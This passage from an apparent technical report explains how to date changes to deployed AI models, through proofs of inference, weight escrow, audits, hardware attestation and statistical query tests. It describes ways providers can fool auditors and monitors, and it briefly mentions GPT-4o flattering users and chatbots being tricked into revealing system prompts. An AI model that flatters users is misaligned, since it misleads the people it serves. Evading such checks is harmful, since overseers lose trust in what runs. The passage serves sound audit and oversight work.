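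The difficulty is producing the proof. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters. *DiFR* (2025) reports 803 seconds for a model with 13 billion. A model needs one run for each token, which is a word or part of one, so at the slower rate an answer of 2,000 tokens would take more than 18 days to prove. Both models are small by commercial standards. Newer proof systems are faster, but *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (November 2026) still identifies the computation needed to produce proofs as the main obstacle.

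*NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of the model separately, so that many machines can share the work. A chain of hashes ties each layer's output to the next layer's input. Other methods need less computation but give weaker evidence. *Towards Verifiable AI* has the provider commit to all the intermediate values of a calculation and then reveal those along a few randomly chosen paths through the network. With TOPLOC, the provider saves a compact code computed from some of the intermediate values, and a checker who has the weights runs the text through the model again and compares the new values with the code.

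| Method | What a successful check shows | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | The committed weights produced this output from this input | 388 seconds to prove and 2.36 seconds to check, for 7 billion parameters |
| *NanoZK* | The same, with one proof per layer | About 22 milliseconds to check a 12-layer model |
| Random paths | The calculation was correct on the paths sampled | About 6 milliseconds to commit, 12 to check, and 3.4 MB of data |
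| TOPLOC | The saved values fit the weights that the checker has | The checker must have the weights and rerun the model |

*IMMACULATE* (2026) also objects that the earlier proof methods work only for calculations that give exactly the same result every time. Results from commercial services vary slightly because different chips round differently. TOPLOC and *DiFR* allow for these small differences, but this leaves some uncertainty about very slight changes to the weights.

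None of these proofs contains a reliable date, so the user or the provider must timestamp each one. The commitment also differs from the hash in a manifest, so someone with access to the weights has to confirm that both come from the same file.

### Escrow agents and evaluators

Software companies have long deposited source code with an **escrow agent**, a neutral firm that gives the code to customers if the company fails. An AI developer could deposit each new version of its weights the same way, along with the prompts, filters and settings.

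Depositing only a hash is cheap and safe, but it adds little to an ordinary timestamp except that the agent can record who made the deposit and what they called it. Depositing the weights is much more useful in a dispute. The agent can compute the hash itself, and the weights survive if the developer deletes its own copy. An expert could also load them years later and test saved answers against them, as TOPLOC requires. But the weights of a leading model are extremely valuable, and every extra copy increases the risk of theft. Encrypting the deposit reduces that risk, but then the agent cannot tell whether the file contains the right model or random numbers.

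Government institutes and private firms test some models before release, and they could record the hash of what they tested. If the service later attests to the same hash, the test results still apply to those weights. Often, though, evaluators send questions over the internet as customers do and never see the weight files. If the developer tells them a hash, they can prove only what the developer told them that day. Their notes still have some value, because the developer can't later change its account without contradicting them. An attested connection would let the evaluators get the hash from the chip instead.

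Evaluators should also find out whether they are testing the final version. Developers sometimes keep training a model after the tests begin, in which case the hash the evaluators recorded will never match that of the public version.

### Auditors whom the developer pays

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which became law in July 2026, covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the annual audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

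The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the Act's rules on safety frameworks and public reports. Like California's SB 53, the Act requires the developer to publish a report that includes the release date by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified model, so the auditor has a reason to check deployment dates. But the audit provisions do not mention hashes or attestation, and an auditor might decide that reading the developer's change log is enough.

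The Act has several rules on independence:

- Neither side may have a financial interest in the other.
- The fee may not depend on the result.
- The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents.
- The auditor's report must describe the methods used, the kind of information reviewed and any conflicts of interest.

Even with a fixed fee, an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient, because the developer chooses the auditor and can pick a different one next year. The developer may also restrict copying and note-taking and require the auditor to work on its premises. Those limits are reasonable for protecting trade secrets, but a strict ban on notes could stop the auditor from leaving with a 64-character hash. The two sides should agree in the contract that the auditor may take the hash, because it reveals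 nothing useful about the weights.

The public gets a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report. The developer must keep the full version for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward, but according to DLA Piper (2026), no state body has an explicit right to see it.

An audit's scope matters as much as the auditor's independence. Apple commissioned an outside examination of Private Cloud Compute. The resulting report from Apple (2026) covers May 2025 to April 2026 and concerns the controls on the system that prepares servers for use. The report is relevant to whether the hardware can be trusted, but it does not establish which model ran on a given day.

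The most important safeguard for dating a change is that the auditor chooses which server to inspect and when. If the developer makes those choices, it can prepare the server beforehand. The auditor should give little notice, supply the random value, and send the signed reply to a timestamp authority before leaving the building. A contract lasting several years, or payment through a fund that many developers pay into, would make the auditor less dependent on pleasing one client. The auditor should also be free to say publicly that the developer refused a request.

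### How often someone has to check

The range for a change is as long as the interval between the checks on either side of it.

If a legal deadline falls at midnight, one of the checks should run at midnight. In the earlier example with the fast clock, the new weights went live in Europe at 00:01:05 Universal Time on 17 March. Daily checks at 09:00 would place the change between 09:00 on the 16th and 09:00 on the 17th, which leaves the day uncertain. Hourly checks on the hour would place it between 00:00 and 01:00 on the 17th, but hourly checks at half past would place it between 23:30 and 00:30, which again leaves the day uncertain.

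Regular checks can also miss a temporary change. Suppose a developer turns off a filter for two hours, at a time unrelated to the schedule of checks. If the checks cover that filter, the chance of catching the change is two hours divided by the time between checks, up to 100%.

| Time between checks | Length of the range for a lasting change | Chance of catching a two-hour change |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 1 hour | 100% |
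| One day | 24 hours | 8.3% |
| One week | 7 days | 1.2% |
| One year | 365 days | 0.02% |

A developer that knows the schedule can avoid detection by restoring the filter before each check. Random timing prevents this. If checks come at random moments, on average once an hour, the chance of catching a two-hour change is 1 − e⁻² ≈ 86%. However, random checks show less precisely when a change occurred. The gap between checks in which a change falls will average two hours, instead of one hour with regular hourly checks, because a change is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one.

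Stored attestations cause a similar loss of precision. *OpenPcc* saves signed statements and reuses them, which reduces attestation time to a few milliseconds per request. If a statement can be up to an hour old, the old weights that an auditor sees at midnight may have been replaced just after 23:00. If the next hourly check, at 01:00, shows new weights, the change could have happened at any time in those two hours.

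All these figures assume that every server changes at once. During a trial on only some servers, the auditor must also check enough of them to find one with the new weights. If 1% of servers have the new weights, a random sample of 100 has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63% chance of including at least one. A sample of 300 raises this to 95%.

### Ways around attestation

Anyone who relies on a chip's signature trusts the company that made the chip. Someone who stole or misused the maker's signing key could certify a fake chip that reports any measurement. Design flaws can also expose the keys inside genuine chips. A signed statement from 2026 may look sound until researchers find such a flaw in 2028, so the auditor should save the chip's software version and the maker's list of known flaws along with the signature. An expert can then work out whether the flaw affected that machine.

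Physical access is a greater concern. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* explains that trusted execution environments mainly protect against other software on the same machine. They usually serve customers who don't trust the cloud company. In a dispute about dates, the suspect may be a developer that owns the data centre and can work on the hardware for as long as it likes. Renting servers from a separate company makes tampering harder, since the developer would need that company's help. Apple takes detailed images of the components before sealing each of its own servers, and an outside observer monitors the checks when the servers reach the data centre. For the servers at Google, Apple records all the hardware in a log that nobody can alter undetected.

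The simplest way for a developer to cheat is to run the old version on 50 attested machines, show those to the auditor, and send most customers to 5,000 others that run the new version. Every signature will be genuine. Apple's phones prevent this by connecting only to servers that pass the check, but someone who uses a chatbot in a web browser normally has no software that makes this check, and the page itself comes from the developer. If the woman in Ohio reached one of the 5,000 other machines, the attestations from 20 March are for a version she never used.

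## Detecting a change by querying the model

Attestation works only if the developer or its host sets it up. A simpler method, open to anyone with an ordinary customer account, is to send the model the same request every hour, save the answers and find the hour at which they start to differ. This can date even a change that the developer did not notice. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites the faults in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025. At their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, yet they worsened Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them. Even an honest change log would therefore not have listed them when they began.

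A model often answers the same request differently even when nothing has changed, so a tester has to compare two sets of answers rather than two single answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) treats this as a standard statistical problem. Let *P* be the probabilities of all the answers the service might have given in March, and *Q* the same for April. The tester assumes that *P* = *Q* and rejects that assumption only if the two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain. The test can raise a false alarm or miss a real change. Its **power** is the share of real changes it catches.

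If the weights are public, the tester can instead get *P* from a copy on their own machine. This shows whether a host is serving the right model today, but determining when a model changed requires answers from the same service at different times.

### Why identical requests get different answers

For each token it writes, a language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The serving software turns the scores *z* into probabilities and draws one token at random:

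probability of token *i* = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) ÷ Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

*T* is the **temperature**, one of the sampling settings. A low temperature makes the highest-scoring token more likely, and at zero the software picks that token.

Answers can still vary at temperature zero, because the scores themselves fluctuate. A busy server processes many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch affects how the chip rounds its arithmetic. Successive requests may also go to different chips. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to GPT-4.1 over two weeks in August 2025. The returned probabilities fluctuated around steady averages, which makes a cheap test possible.

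### Log probability tracking

Some services return the logarithms of the most likely tokens' probabilities, called log probabilities, along with the answer. A probability of 50% has a log probability of −0.69, and a probability of 5% has one of −3.00. OpenRouter is a gateway to models from more than 60 providers, and each of its endpoints is an address at which one provider serves one model. Chauvin and colleagues tried its 710 working endpoints, and 164 of them (23%) returned log probabilities.

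The test works as follows:

1. Send "x" and request one token in reply, with the log probabilities of the likeliest candidates for that token. Services return between 5 and 20 of them.
2. Repeat this until there are *N* replies from each of two periods.
3. If a candidate is missing from one reply, give it the lowest log probability in that reply. Its true value cannot be higher.
4. Average each candidate's log probability within each period.
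5. Take the distance between the two averages for each candidate, and average those distances.

In symbols, with *n* candidates and averages *a*ᵢ before and *b*ᵢ after:

*S* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|

Here is an invented example with two candidates:

| Candidate token | Average before | Average after | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "x" | −0.51 | −0.61 | 0.10 |
| "Hello" | −2.30 | −2.26 | 0.04 |

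So *S* = (0.10 + 0.04) ÷ 2 = 0.07. Whether 0.07 is large depends on how much this endpoint normally fluctuates, which a **permutation test** measures from the replies. The tester mixes all the replies, splits them at random into two groups of the original size and computes *S* again. The *p*-value is the share of many such splits in which *S* is at least as large as in the real split. If nothing changed, the real split is equivalent to a random one, so its *S* should be similar to the others.

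With only three replies from each side, there are 20 ways to split the six replies into two equal groups. The actual split always ties with the one that swaps the two sides, so the *p*-value can never fall below 2 ÷ 20 = 0.1, which is weak evidence of a change.

A one-letter prompt can reveal a change in a model with billions of weights, because training usually alters all the weights at once, and that affects the reply to any prompt. Chauvin and colleagues compared 16 prompts of up to 33 tokens, and the longest one improved accuracy by only about one percentage point.

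### Accuracy and cost

To measure accuracy, Chauvin and colleagues altered five small open models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, in 290 ways by training them a little further, deleting some weights or adding random noise. They compared their method with Model Equality Testing, which uses longer answers, and with 100 algebra questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for models. The accuracy score in the table is the chance that a test rates a randomly chosen changed model as more different from the original than an unchanged one, so guessing would score 0.5.

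| Method | Accuracy | 95% interval | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | 0.864–0.958 | $0.14 |
| MMLU algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802–0.944 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | 0.612–0.731 | $146 |

The first two intervals overlap, so the lead over the algebra questions in overall accuracy is uncertain, but the difference in cost is certain. The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices and one answer to each prompt every hour. At that rate, the ten answers on each side used in these tests take 20 hours to collect. Price matters because monitoring has to continue for years. An earlier project, DailyBench, ran a benchmark on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

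Log probability tracking was also much more sensitive to small changes. It reliably detected the deletion of one weight in 1,024, while the algebra questions required one in 16 and Model Equality Testing one in two. Log probability tracking could also detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. All three methods had trouble with LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. In one small model, a single LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step did. This weakness could matter in practice because light fine-tuning is one of the techniques behind Claude Fable 5's safeguards.

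### Watching 189 endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues then queried 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months and collected over 1.7 million replies. Each hour, they compared the 24 replies before a chosen point in time with the 24 after it. They reported a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. The 1.0 threshold is strict, since an average distance of that size means that the candidates' probabilities typically rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7.

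The study found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three of the changes affected models with downloadable weights, which users might expect to be the most stable. None of the 19 OpenAI endpoints showed a change, but the strict detection rule could have missed small ones.

In June and July 2025 the researchers wrote to some of the providers about the changes found by then, but no provider confirmed any details. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Without confirmation, nobody knows how many of the 37 detected changes were real or how many others the rule missed.

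### Finding the hour

Although each comparison covers 48 hours, it can locate a change much more precisely. In the earlier example, the new weights went live in Europe at 00:01:05 Universal Time on 17 March. Suppose a tester in Paris sends "x" every hour on the hour, so the reply at 00:00 comes from the old weights and the one at 01:00 from the new. As the dividing line moves forward, *S* rises and then falls:

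| Dividing line | New replies in the earlier 24 | New replies in the later 24 | *S*, as a share of its maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 March, 00:00–01:00 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 16 March, 12:00–13:00 | 0 | 12 | 50% |
| 17 March, 00:00–01:00 | 0 | 24 | 100% |
| 17 March, 12:00–13:00 | 12 | 24 | 50% |
| 18 March, 00:00–01:00 | 24 | 24 | 0% |

These shares don't account for noise. The peak falls on the hour of the change, but the tester can compute it only after the 24th new reply arrives, at midnight on 18 March.

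The alarm usually goes off before *S* peaks, so the expert should not take its dividing line as the date of the change. If the alarm is set to a third of the maximum, it goes off for the line between 08:00 and 09:00 on 16 March, when eight of the 24 replies after it are new. That line is 16 hours too early and falls on the wrong day. The expert should wait for the peak and then look at the individual replies around it. One hour either side of the peak, *S* is still at 96% of its maximum, so noise can easily move the peak by an hour or more. If the change was large, a sudden jump in the hourly values will still show the right hour. If it was small, the expert should report a range of several hours.

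Some changes are obvious from a single reply. Between 16:00 and 17:00 Universal Time on 24 September 2025, the researchers' one-token requests to GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter began to fail because OpenAI had started requiring at least 16 output tokens for such requests.

The tester's own records need reliable dates too. Having an outside service timestamp each day's replies shows that the tester didn't write them later.

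### Nine false alarms a year

A test with a threshold of 0.001 raises a false alarm in one comparison out of 1,000, which sounds safe. But hourly monitoring makes 24 × 365 = 8,760 comparisons a year:

8,760 × 0.001 = 8.76

A model that never changes will set off about nine alarms a year by chance, and 189 such endpoints would set off about 1,656. These alarms tend to come in clusters because successive comparisons share most of their replies, but this doesn't change the average. A lawyer could probably find a false alarm close to a date that suits their case.

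The tester can keep the chance of any false alarm in a year below 5% by lowering the threshold to 0.05 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 0.0000057, where 8,760 is the number of hourly tests in a year. Ten replies on each side are too few for this threshold, because they allow only 184,756 splits and the *p*-value can't go below about 0.000011. With 24 on each side, there are more than 30 trillion splits. The computer needn't try all of them, but it must try at least several hundred thousand to measure such a small *p*-value.

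Checking each alarm by comparing new replies with ones saved well before it, leaving out the replies that set it off, is also sensible. If this second test also has a threshold of 0.001, fewer than one false alarm per century should pass both tests.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses **e-values**, which accumulate evidence over time. An e-value works like the winnings from a series of bets that the model has changed. If it hasn't changed, the bets are fair or worse, so someone who starts with $1 has at most a one in 1,000 chance of ever reaching $1,000, no matter how many bets they make. The tester can therefore keep checking without false alarms piling up. But the paper compares every new sample with the same baseline, so an unusual baseline would affect all the comparisons.

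The Stability Monitor system sends 800 short requests for each sample. In trials with hourly samples, it detected four kinds of change at the next sample: a different model, a newer version, new serving software and compressed weights. It took 18 samples to detect a small drop in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6. That alarm came about 18 hours after the change, so its time shows only the latest the change could have happened.

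### Tests that need only the text

Most services return no log probabilities, and a tester who has only the text needs more of it, or better-chosen prompts.

Model Equality Testing sends 25 prompts, each an opening from a Wikipedia article to continue, and collects about ten answers of up to 50 tokens to each. For any two answers to the same prompt, it counts the positions at which both have the same token. It then computes

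average matches within *P* + average matches within *Q* − 2 × average matches between *P* and *Q*

If the model hasn't changed, the old answers resemble the new ones as much as they resemble each other, and the test result is close to zero. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median power of 77.4% for detecting compressed weights and watermarks (hidden statistical patterns in the text). In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints, at a cost of less than $1 per audit, and found that 11 gave answers that differed from those produced by the weights Meta had published.

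The test's power depends on seeing the individual tokens, but commercial services often return only plain text. When Gao and colleagues compared answers character by character, the test detected a mild compression of one Llama model, to 8-bit numbers, only 7% of the time, barely above the false-alarm rate. It still caught most replacements of one model by another.

B3IT, the method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, needs only one token. It looks for **border inputs**, prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely output. These are useful because of the temperature formula. If two tokens have equal scores, each comes up half the time. If new training then raises one score by 0.01, the odds at a temperature of 1 become e⁰·⁰¹, or about 1.01 to 1, which is too small a change to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, they become e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1, and the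 other token almost never appears. Chauvin and colleagues prove in general that as the temperature approaches zero, a tied prompt becomes extremely sensitive to almost any small change in the weights, while an untied one stops reacting at all.

Rounding and fluctuating scores produce many exact ties, which in theory should almost never happen. To find border inputs, the tester sends thousands of very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that get more than one answer. This search found at least one border input on 78% of 131 endpoints. The tester then collects 50 reference answers to each of five border inputs, and three new answers to each at every later check.

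Three answers per prompt would be too few. If two tokens each come up half the time, the chance of getting the same one three times in a row is 2 × (½)³ = 25%, even if the model hasn't changed. The chance of this happening on all five prompts is 0.25⁵, or about 0.001, which would produce about nine false alarms a year with hourly checks, or one every three years with daily checks.

On small altered models, B3IT scored 0.9 for accuracy at a cost of $2.20 a year. Model Equality Testing, adapted to temperature zero, scored 0.61 at about the same cost and reached 0.88 only at $67 a year.

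Chauvin and colleagues also checked 53 commercial endpoints daily for 23 days. To avoid false alarms, they counted a change only if the answers had been stable for at least four days before it and stayed different for at least four days after it, so they would have missed brief changes. They found eight changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them, made on 29 January 2026, when the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a larger model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. This shows that the method works on a live service, although replacing the whole model is about the easiest change to detect.

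Chauvin reports in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* that many services behave differently at a temperature of exactly zero than at temperatures just above it. The cause is unknown, but it may be special rules in the services' software. A tester should therefore not switch between the two during a test.

### API-TAIL and partial replacement

A provider may send only some requests to another model, either to save money or because it is partway through a rollout. Averages across all answers then change very little. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for individual answers that the advertised model would have been unlikely to write. The test requires a copy of that model's weights, so it suits open models.

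The tester runs each answer through the local copy and measures how surprising its tokens are, where surprise is the log probability with the sign reversed:

*z* = (actual surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation

Honest providers choose different temperatures and other settings, which shift all the scores together. API-TAIL therefore first finds the temperature at which the *z* scores average roughly zero, then counts the answers with *z* above 3. If the scores followed a normal distribution, 200 honest answers should contain about 0.3 of these. Mei and colleagues set the actual limits between five and eight by simulating many honest configurations.

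With 200 requests, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest endpoints. For 10% replacement, the power was at least 69% in 13 of 16 combinations of model and request type. The table shows how much the power depends on the substitute model when the advertised model is Qwen3.8-27B.

| Substitute and length of answer | 5% replaced | 10% replaced | 25% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, short | 76% | 100% | 100% |
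| Previous Qwen version from an outside provider, short | 9% | 33% | 73% |
| Previous Qwen version from an outside provider, long | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Previous Qwen version from its developer, long | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The last row is the most worrying for anyone trying to date an update, because even 400 requests did not help there, and an update often replaces a model with a closely related one.

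A single audit can't show when a model changed, so the tester has to repeat it and find the first batch with too many surprising answers. At a false-alarm rate of 6.9%, daily audits would flag an unchanged endpoint about 25 times a year, so one flagged batch is not enough to establish a change.

### The dispute over software-only tests

Cai and colleagues tried software-only tests against a provider that cheats, for instance by serving compressed weights or randomly mixing in a cheaper model, and concluded that the tests are unreliable. Comparing texts took many queries and missed subtle substitutions, and the methods based on log probabilities failed because of random fluctuation.

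Log probability tracking largely overcomes that last problem. Because of fluctuation, checking whether two replies match exactly is useless, but averages over 10 or 24 replies are steady enough to compare. However, Chauvin and colleagues made ordinary changes to models and did not try to hide them, so their results don't address the objection about cheating.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, by Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), addresses cheating by comparing a service with an authentic local copy of the model and avoiding query patterns that a provider could recognise and reroute. The test outperformed earlier methods at detecting compression, harmful fine-tuning and complete replacement. But when Mei and colleagues set it to tolerate the same honest settings as API-TAIL, it detected none of the cases with 10% replacement in 200 requests, nor did Model Equality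 Testing detect any. Mei and colleagues adapted both tests themselves and were promoting their own method, so an independent comparison would be useful.

Cai and colleagues' conclusion still holds for a provider determined to deceive. The later tests are useful for detecting changes that nobody is hiding, which are probably the majority. In a dispute over dates, an alarm that a second test confirms is good evidence of a change, but the absence of an alarm is only weak evidence that nothing changed.

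### New weights or new machines

In December 2025, Stability Monitor raised an alarm about a model hosted by the provider Parasail. Parasail confirmed that it had moved the model to another hardware supplier after a machine failed, so the alarm was not caused by a change to the weights. Alarms also cannot date a change when an endpoint is always unstable. In November 2025, Leshin and colleagues found that almost every sample of one model on DeepInfra triggered an alarm, while the same model never triggered one on its developer's own service.

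Log probabilities sometimes suggest the cause of a change. On one endpoint run by the provider Chutes, the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, so probably only the table that converts numbers into text had changed. Usually, though, the expert can say only that something affecting the answers changed.

OpenAI's system fingerprint changes far too often to show when a model was altered. In the spring of 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 fingerprints by sending identical requests in groups of 100, at temperature zero and with a fixed random seed, so any variation came from OpenAI's side.

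| Model name | Share of the commonest fingerprint | Different fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

Differences in hardware or serving software are a more likely cause of the different fingerprints than new weights. If each fingerprint stood for new weights, OpenAI would have replaced the weights of its dated April 2025 model about every nine hours for two months, which is not believable. Log probability tracking is consistent with this, as it detected no change in gpt-4o-2024-08-06 between June and December 2025, although that was before the fingerprint study began.

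The fingerprints are more informative as a group. The undated name "gpt-4o" shared 121 of its 137 fingerprints with gpt-4o-2024-08-06 and none with the other two dated versions, which fits OpenAI's documentation that the undated name pointed to the August version. If another version's fingerprints had replaced the shared ones mid-study, that would have been decent evidence of when OpenAI redirected the name.

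### What the queries can miss

Detecting a change to a particular safeguard requires prompts that trigger it. For example, the letter "x" will not trigger a filter for medical questions, so hourly replies to it could stay the same on the day a developer removes that filter. Tests of the first token can also miss a setting that only makes answers shorter. A tester in Paris will not detect a trial limited to American accounts.

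A provider can defeat the tests if it recognises the queries. A customer who sends "x" every hour is easy to spot, and the provider could route that customer's queries to an old copy of the model or replay saved replies. Chauvin and colleagues argue that this would risk inconsistencies elsewhere and, if discovered, damage the provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. That may deter a company that is merely careless about announcing changes, but probably not one facing a large fine. Ristea and Mavroudis recommend making the queries look like normal traffic and spreading them over different locations and network addresses. Even disguised queries will miss the change if the provider has tuned its new version to give the old answers.

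Finally, the monitoring has to begin before the change. A tester who starts on 1 April has no replies from February for comparison. Monitoring costs $0.14 a year, so an auditor can afford to start before any dispute, but most people who need to date a change will not have done so.

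## Reconstructing the date of a past change

If nobody was monitoring a model when it changed, an expert has to rely on records that people saved for other reasons, such as a chat that a user emailed to a friend or the answers from an old benchmark run. The weights also contain clues, if the expert can get a copy. This evidence rarely dates a change to the hour.

### Saved answers, prompts and complaints

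A saved answer narrows the possible dates of a change only if the expert can tell which version of the model produced it. A single chat is rarely enough to tell, but the expert can statistically compare several hundred stored benchmark answers with those from a later run.

| What survives | Where its date comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chat transcript | The company's server, if the user shared or exported the chat; otherwise the user's word | Anyone can edit a screenshot, and the model's name rarely identifies the version |
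| Stored benchmark answers | The tester's logs | The tester may have published the results long after the run |
| Copied system prompt | A date line inside the prompt, or the site where somebody posted it | The copy may be incomplete, or the model may have made part of it up |
| Public complaint | The social network or forum | It may concern an older change, or no change at all |

Benchmark records of a changed model can predate the developer's announcement. On 27 March 2025, OpenAI announced an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Willison (2025), a programmer and blogger, noted that day that the new version was already second on LM Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. It was listed there as "2025-0-26", presumably a misprint for 26 March. A ranking needs votes, so LM Arena's records probably contain answers that the new version gave before the announcement.

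Outsiders get system prompts by tricking a chatbot into repeating its instructions. Many prompts include the current date, which the serving software fills in. That line can show when the copy was made, but whoever posts the copy could change it.

The time between two copies of a prompt also matters. When GPT-4o began flattering its users in April 2025, Willison (2025) compared prompts from before and after OpenAI's first fix and at first blamed a line about matching the user's "vibe" in the older one. OpenAI later confirmed that the line was not the cause, and other observers pointed out that it had been there much longer. A copy dated 27 March, four weeks before the update, already contains it.

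Although user complaints are easy to find, they are hard to interpret. On 6 June 2025, OpenAI announced that it was withdrawing a version of its o4-mini model, deployed less than a week earlier, because its monitoring had detected a rise in content flags. In the forum thread *OpenAI is rolling back an o4-mini snapshot* (2025), a user wondered whether this was why ChatGPT had kept flagging a rewriting request "the other day", but had already discarded the conversation. The complaint is almost useless for dating the change because it gives no exact date and was prompted by the announcement.

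### The latest events a model knows

A model's weights can be no older than the latest unpredictable event the model can describe, as long as the expert has turned off web search and checked that the prompt does not contain the answer.

Developers usually publish a "knowledge cutoff", the date at which they stopped collecting training data, but it can be a poor guide to what the model knows. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023. They then measured how familiar each month's versions were to a model, using **perplexity**:

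perplexity = exp(average surprise per token)

Surprise is again the negative log probability, so familiar text has low perplexity. The month with the lowest perplexity is called the effective cutoff.

| Models | Newest material in the training data | Effective cutoff for Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, GPT-Neo and GPT-J | Wikipedia copy from March 2020 | March 2020 |
| RedPajama | Wikipedia copy from March 2023 | Mid-2019 |
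| FalconRW | Web pages up to February 2023, without Wikipedia's own site | Around January 2020 |

RedPajama's effective cutoff is nearly four years too early because over 80% of the Wikipedia text in its training data came from versions older than 2023. A web crawl from 2023 picks up many old copies of articles on other sites, and the software that removes duplicates misses copies with small differences. A model with an early effective cutoff may therefore still have recent weights. The method also needs the probability of every token in a text that the expert supplies, and few hosted services return these probabilities.

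An expert can ask a model questions about the news through an ordinary chat window and look for the date after which its accuracy drops. *LLMLagBench* (2025) has 1,713 such questions, all about events that nobody could have predicted, such as the death of the actor Adan Canto on 8 January 2024. The resulting estimate can disagree with the developer's own figures. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, *Re-Search* (2026) quotes a public summary in which the developer says it collected some of the data no later than about May 2025, and an audit in which Jia put the effective cutoff in July.

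Regular events give much wider ranges. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) points out that if a model names PyeongChang as the latest host of the Winter Olympics, its answer is consistent with any current year from 2018 to 2021.

These clues can also separate two versions with the same name. On 29 January 2025, OpenAI's release notes announced that GPT-4o's cutoff had moved from November 2023 to June 2024. A saved answer that shows knowledge of an April 2024 election without a web search probably came from the newer version. But someone with only the new weights could conclude only that they dated from June 2024 or later, and users didn't get them until seven months after the cutoff. An update that only changes the model's tone may not move the cutoff.

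### Which of two versions came first

Suppose a court orders a developer to hand over two files of model weights, neither with a reliable date. If one version was derived from the other, it may be possible to tell from the weights alone which came first.

Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, reconstruct family trees of models in two steps. They link the models whose weights are closest together, then work out the direction of each link from the **kurtosis** of the weights *w*, which measures how many extreme values there are:

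kurtosis = average of (*w* − *μ*)⁴ ÷ (average of (*w* − *μ*)²)²

Here *μ* is the average weight. Four weights of −1, −1, 1 and 1 have a kurtosis of 1. Eight weights, consisting of one −2, one 2 and six zeros, have the same average and spread but a kurtosis of 4. Horwitz and colleagues found that kurtosis rises during broad training on general data and falls during specialised fine-tuning. So if the later training was specialised, the file with the higher kurtosis is the older one.

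On image-recognition models, the method got 94–100% of links right, including their direction, when all the models had the same kind of fine-tuning. With a mixture of ordinary fine-tuning and LoRA, it got about 90% right within each family. Among five public versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, it got all but one link right. It mistook version 1.4 for a descendant of version 1.3, when the two are siblings.

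The expert has to know which kind of training came last, because a wrong assumption reverses the inferred order of the versions. Horwitz and colleagues had to reverse their rule for Stable Diffusion because each new version had more general training. A commercial update may combine both kinds.

*Witness Overlap* (2026) uses a third model from the same family instead. For example, if models had only two weights, a parent could be at (0, 0) and its two children at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The changes from the parent to the two children are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which don't overlap. The changes from the first child to the parent and the second child are (−1, 0) and (−1, 1), which overlap because both undo the first child's training. The test therefore picks the model with the lower overlap as the parent. In an evaluation covering 176 language-model checkpoints, it put more than 93% of parent–child pairs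 in the right order.

A developer can also withhold a version. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) assumes that the collection contains every intermediate model, which is not a safe assumption in a lawsuit.

### Traces of the training order

A palimpsest is a parchment on which traces of erased writing remain under the new text. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, use a similar effect to test whether one model descends from another. Models remember the text they saw late in training slightly better than the text they saw early. The test has three steps:

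1. Take a sample of the original model's training texts, with the order in which the model saw them.
2. Measure the probability that the suspect model gives to each text.
3. Check whether later texts tend to have higher probabilities.

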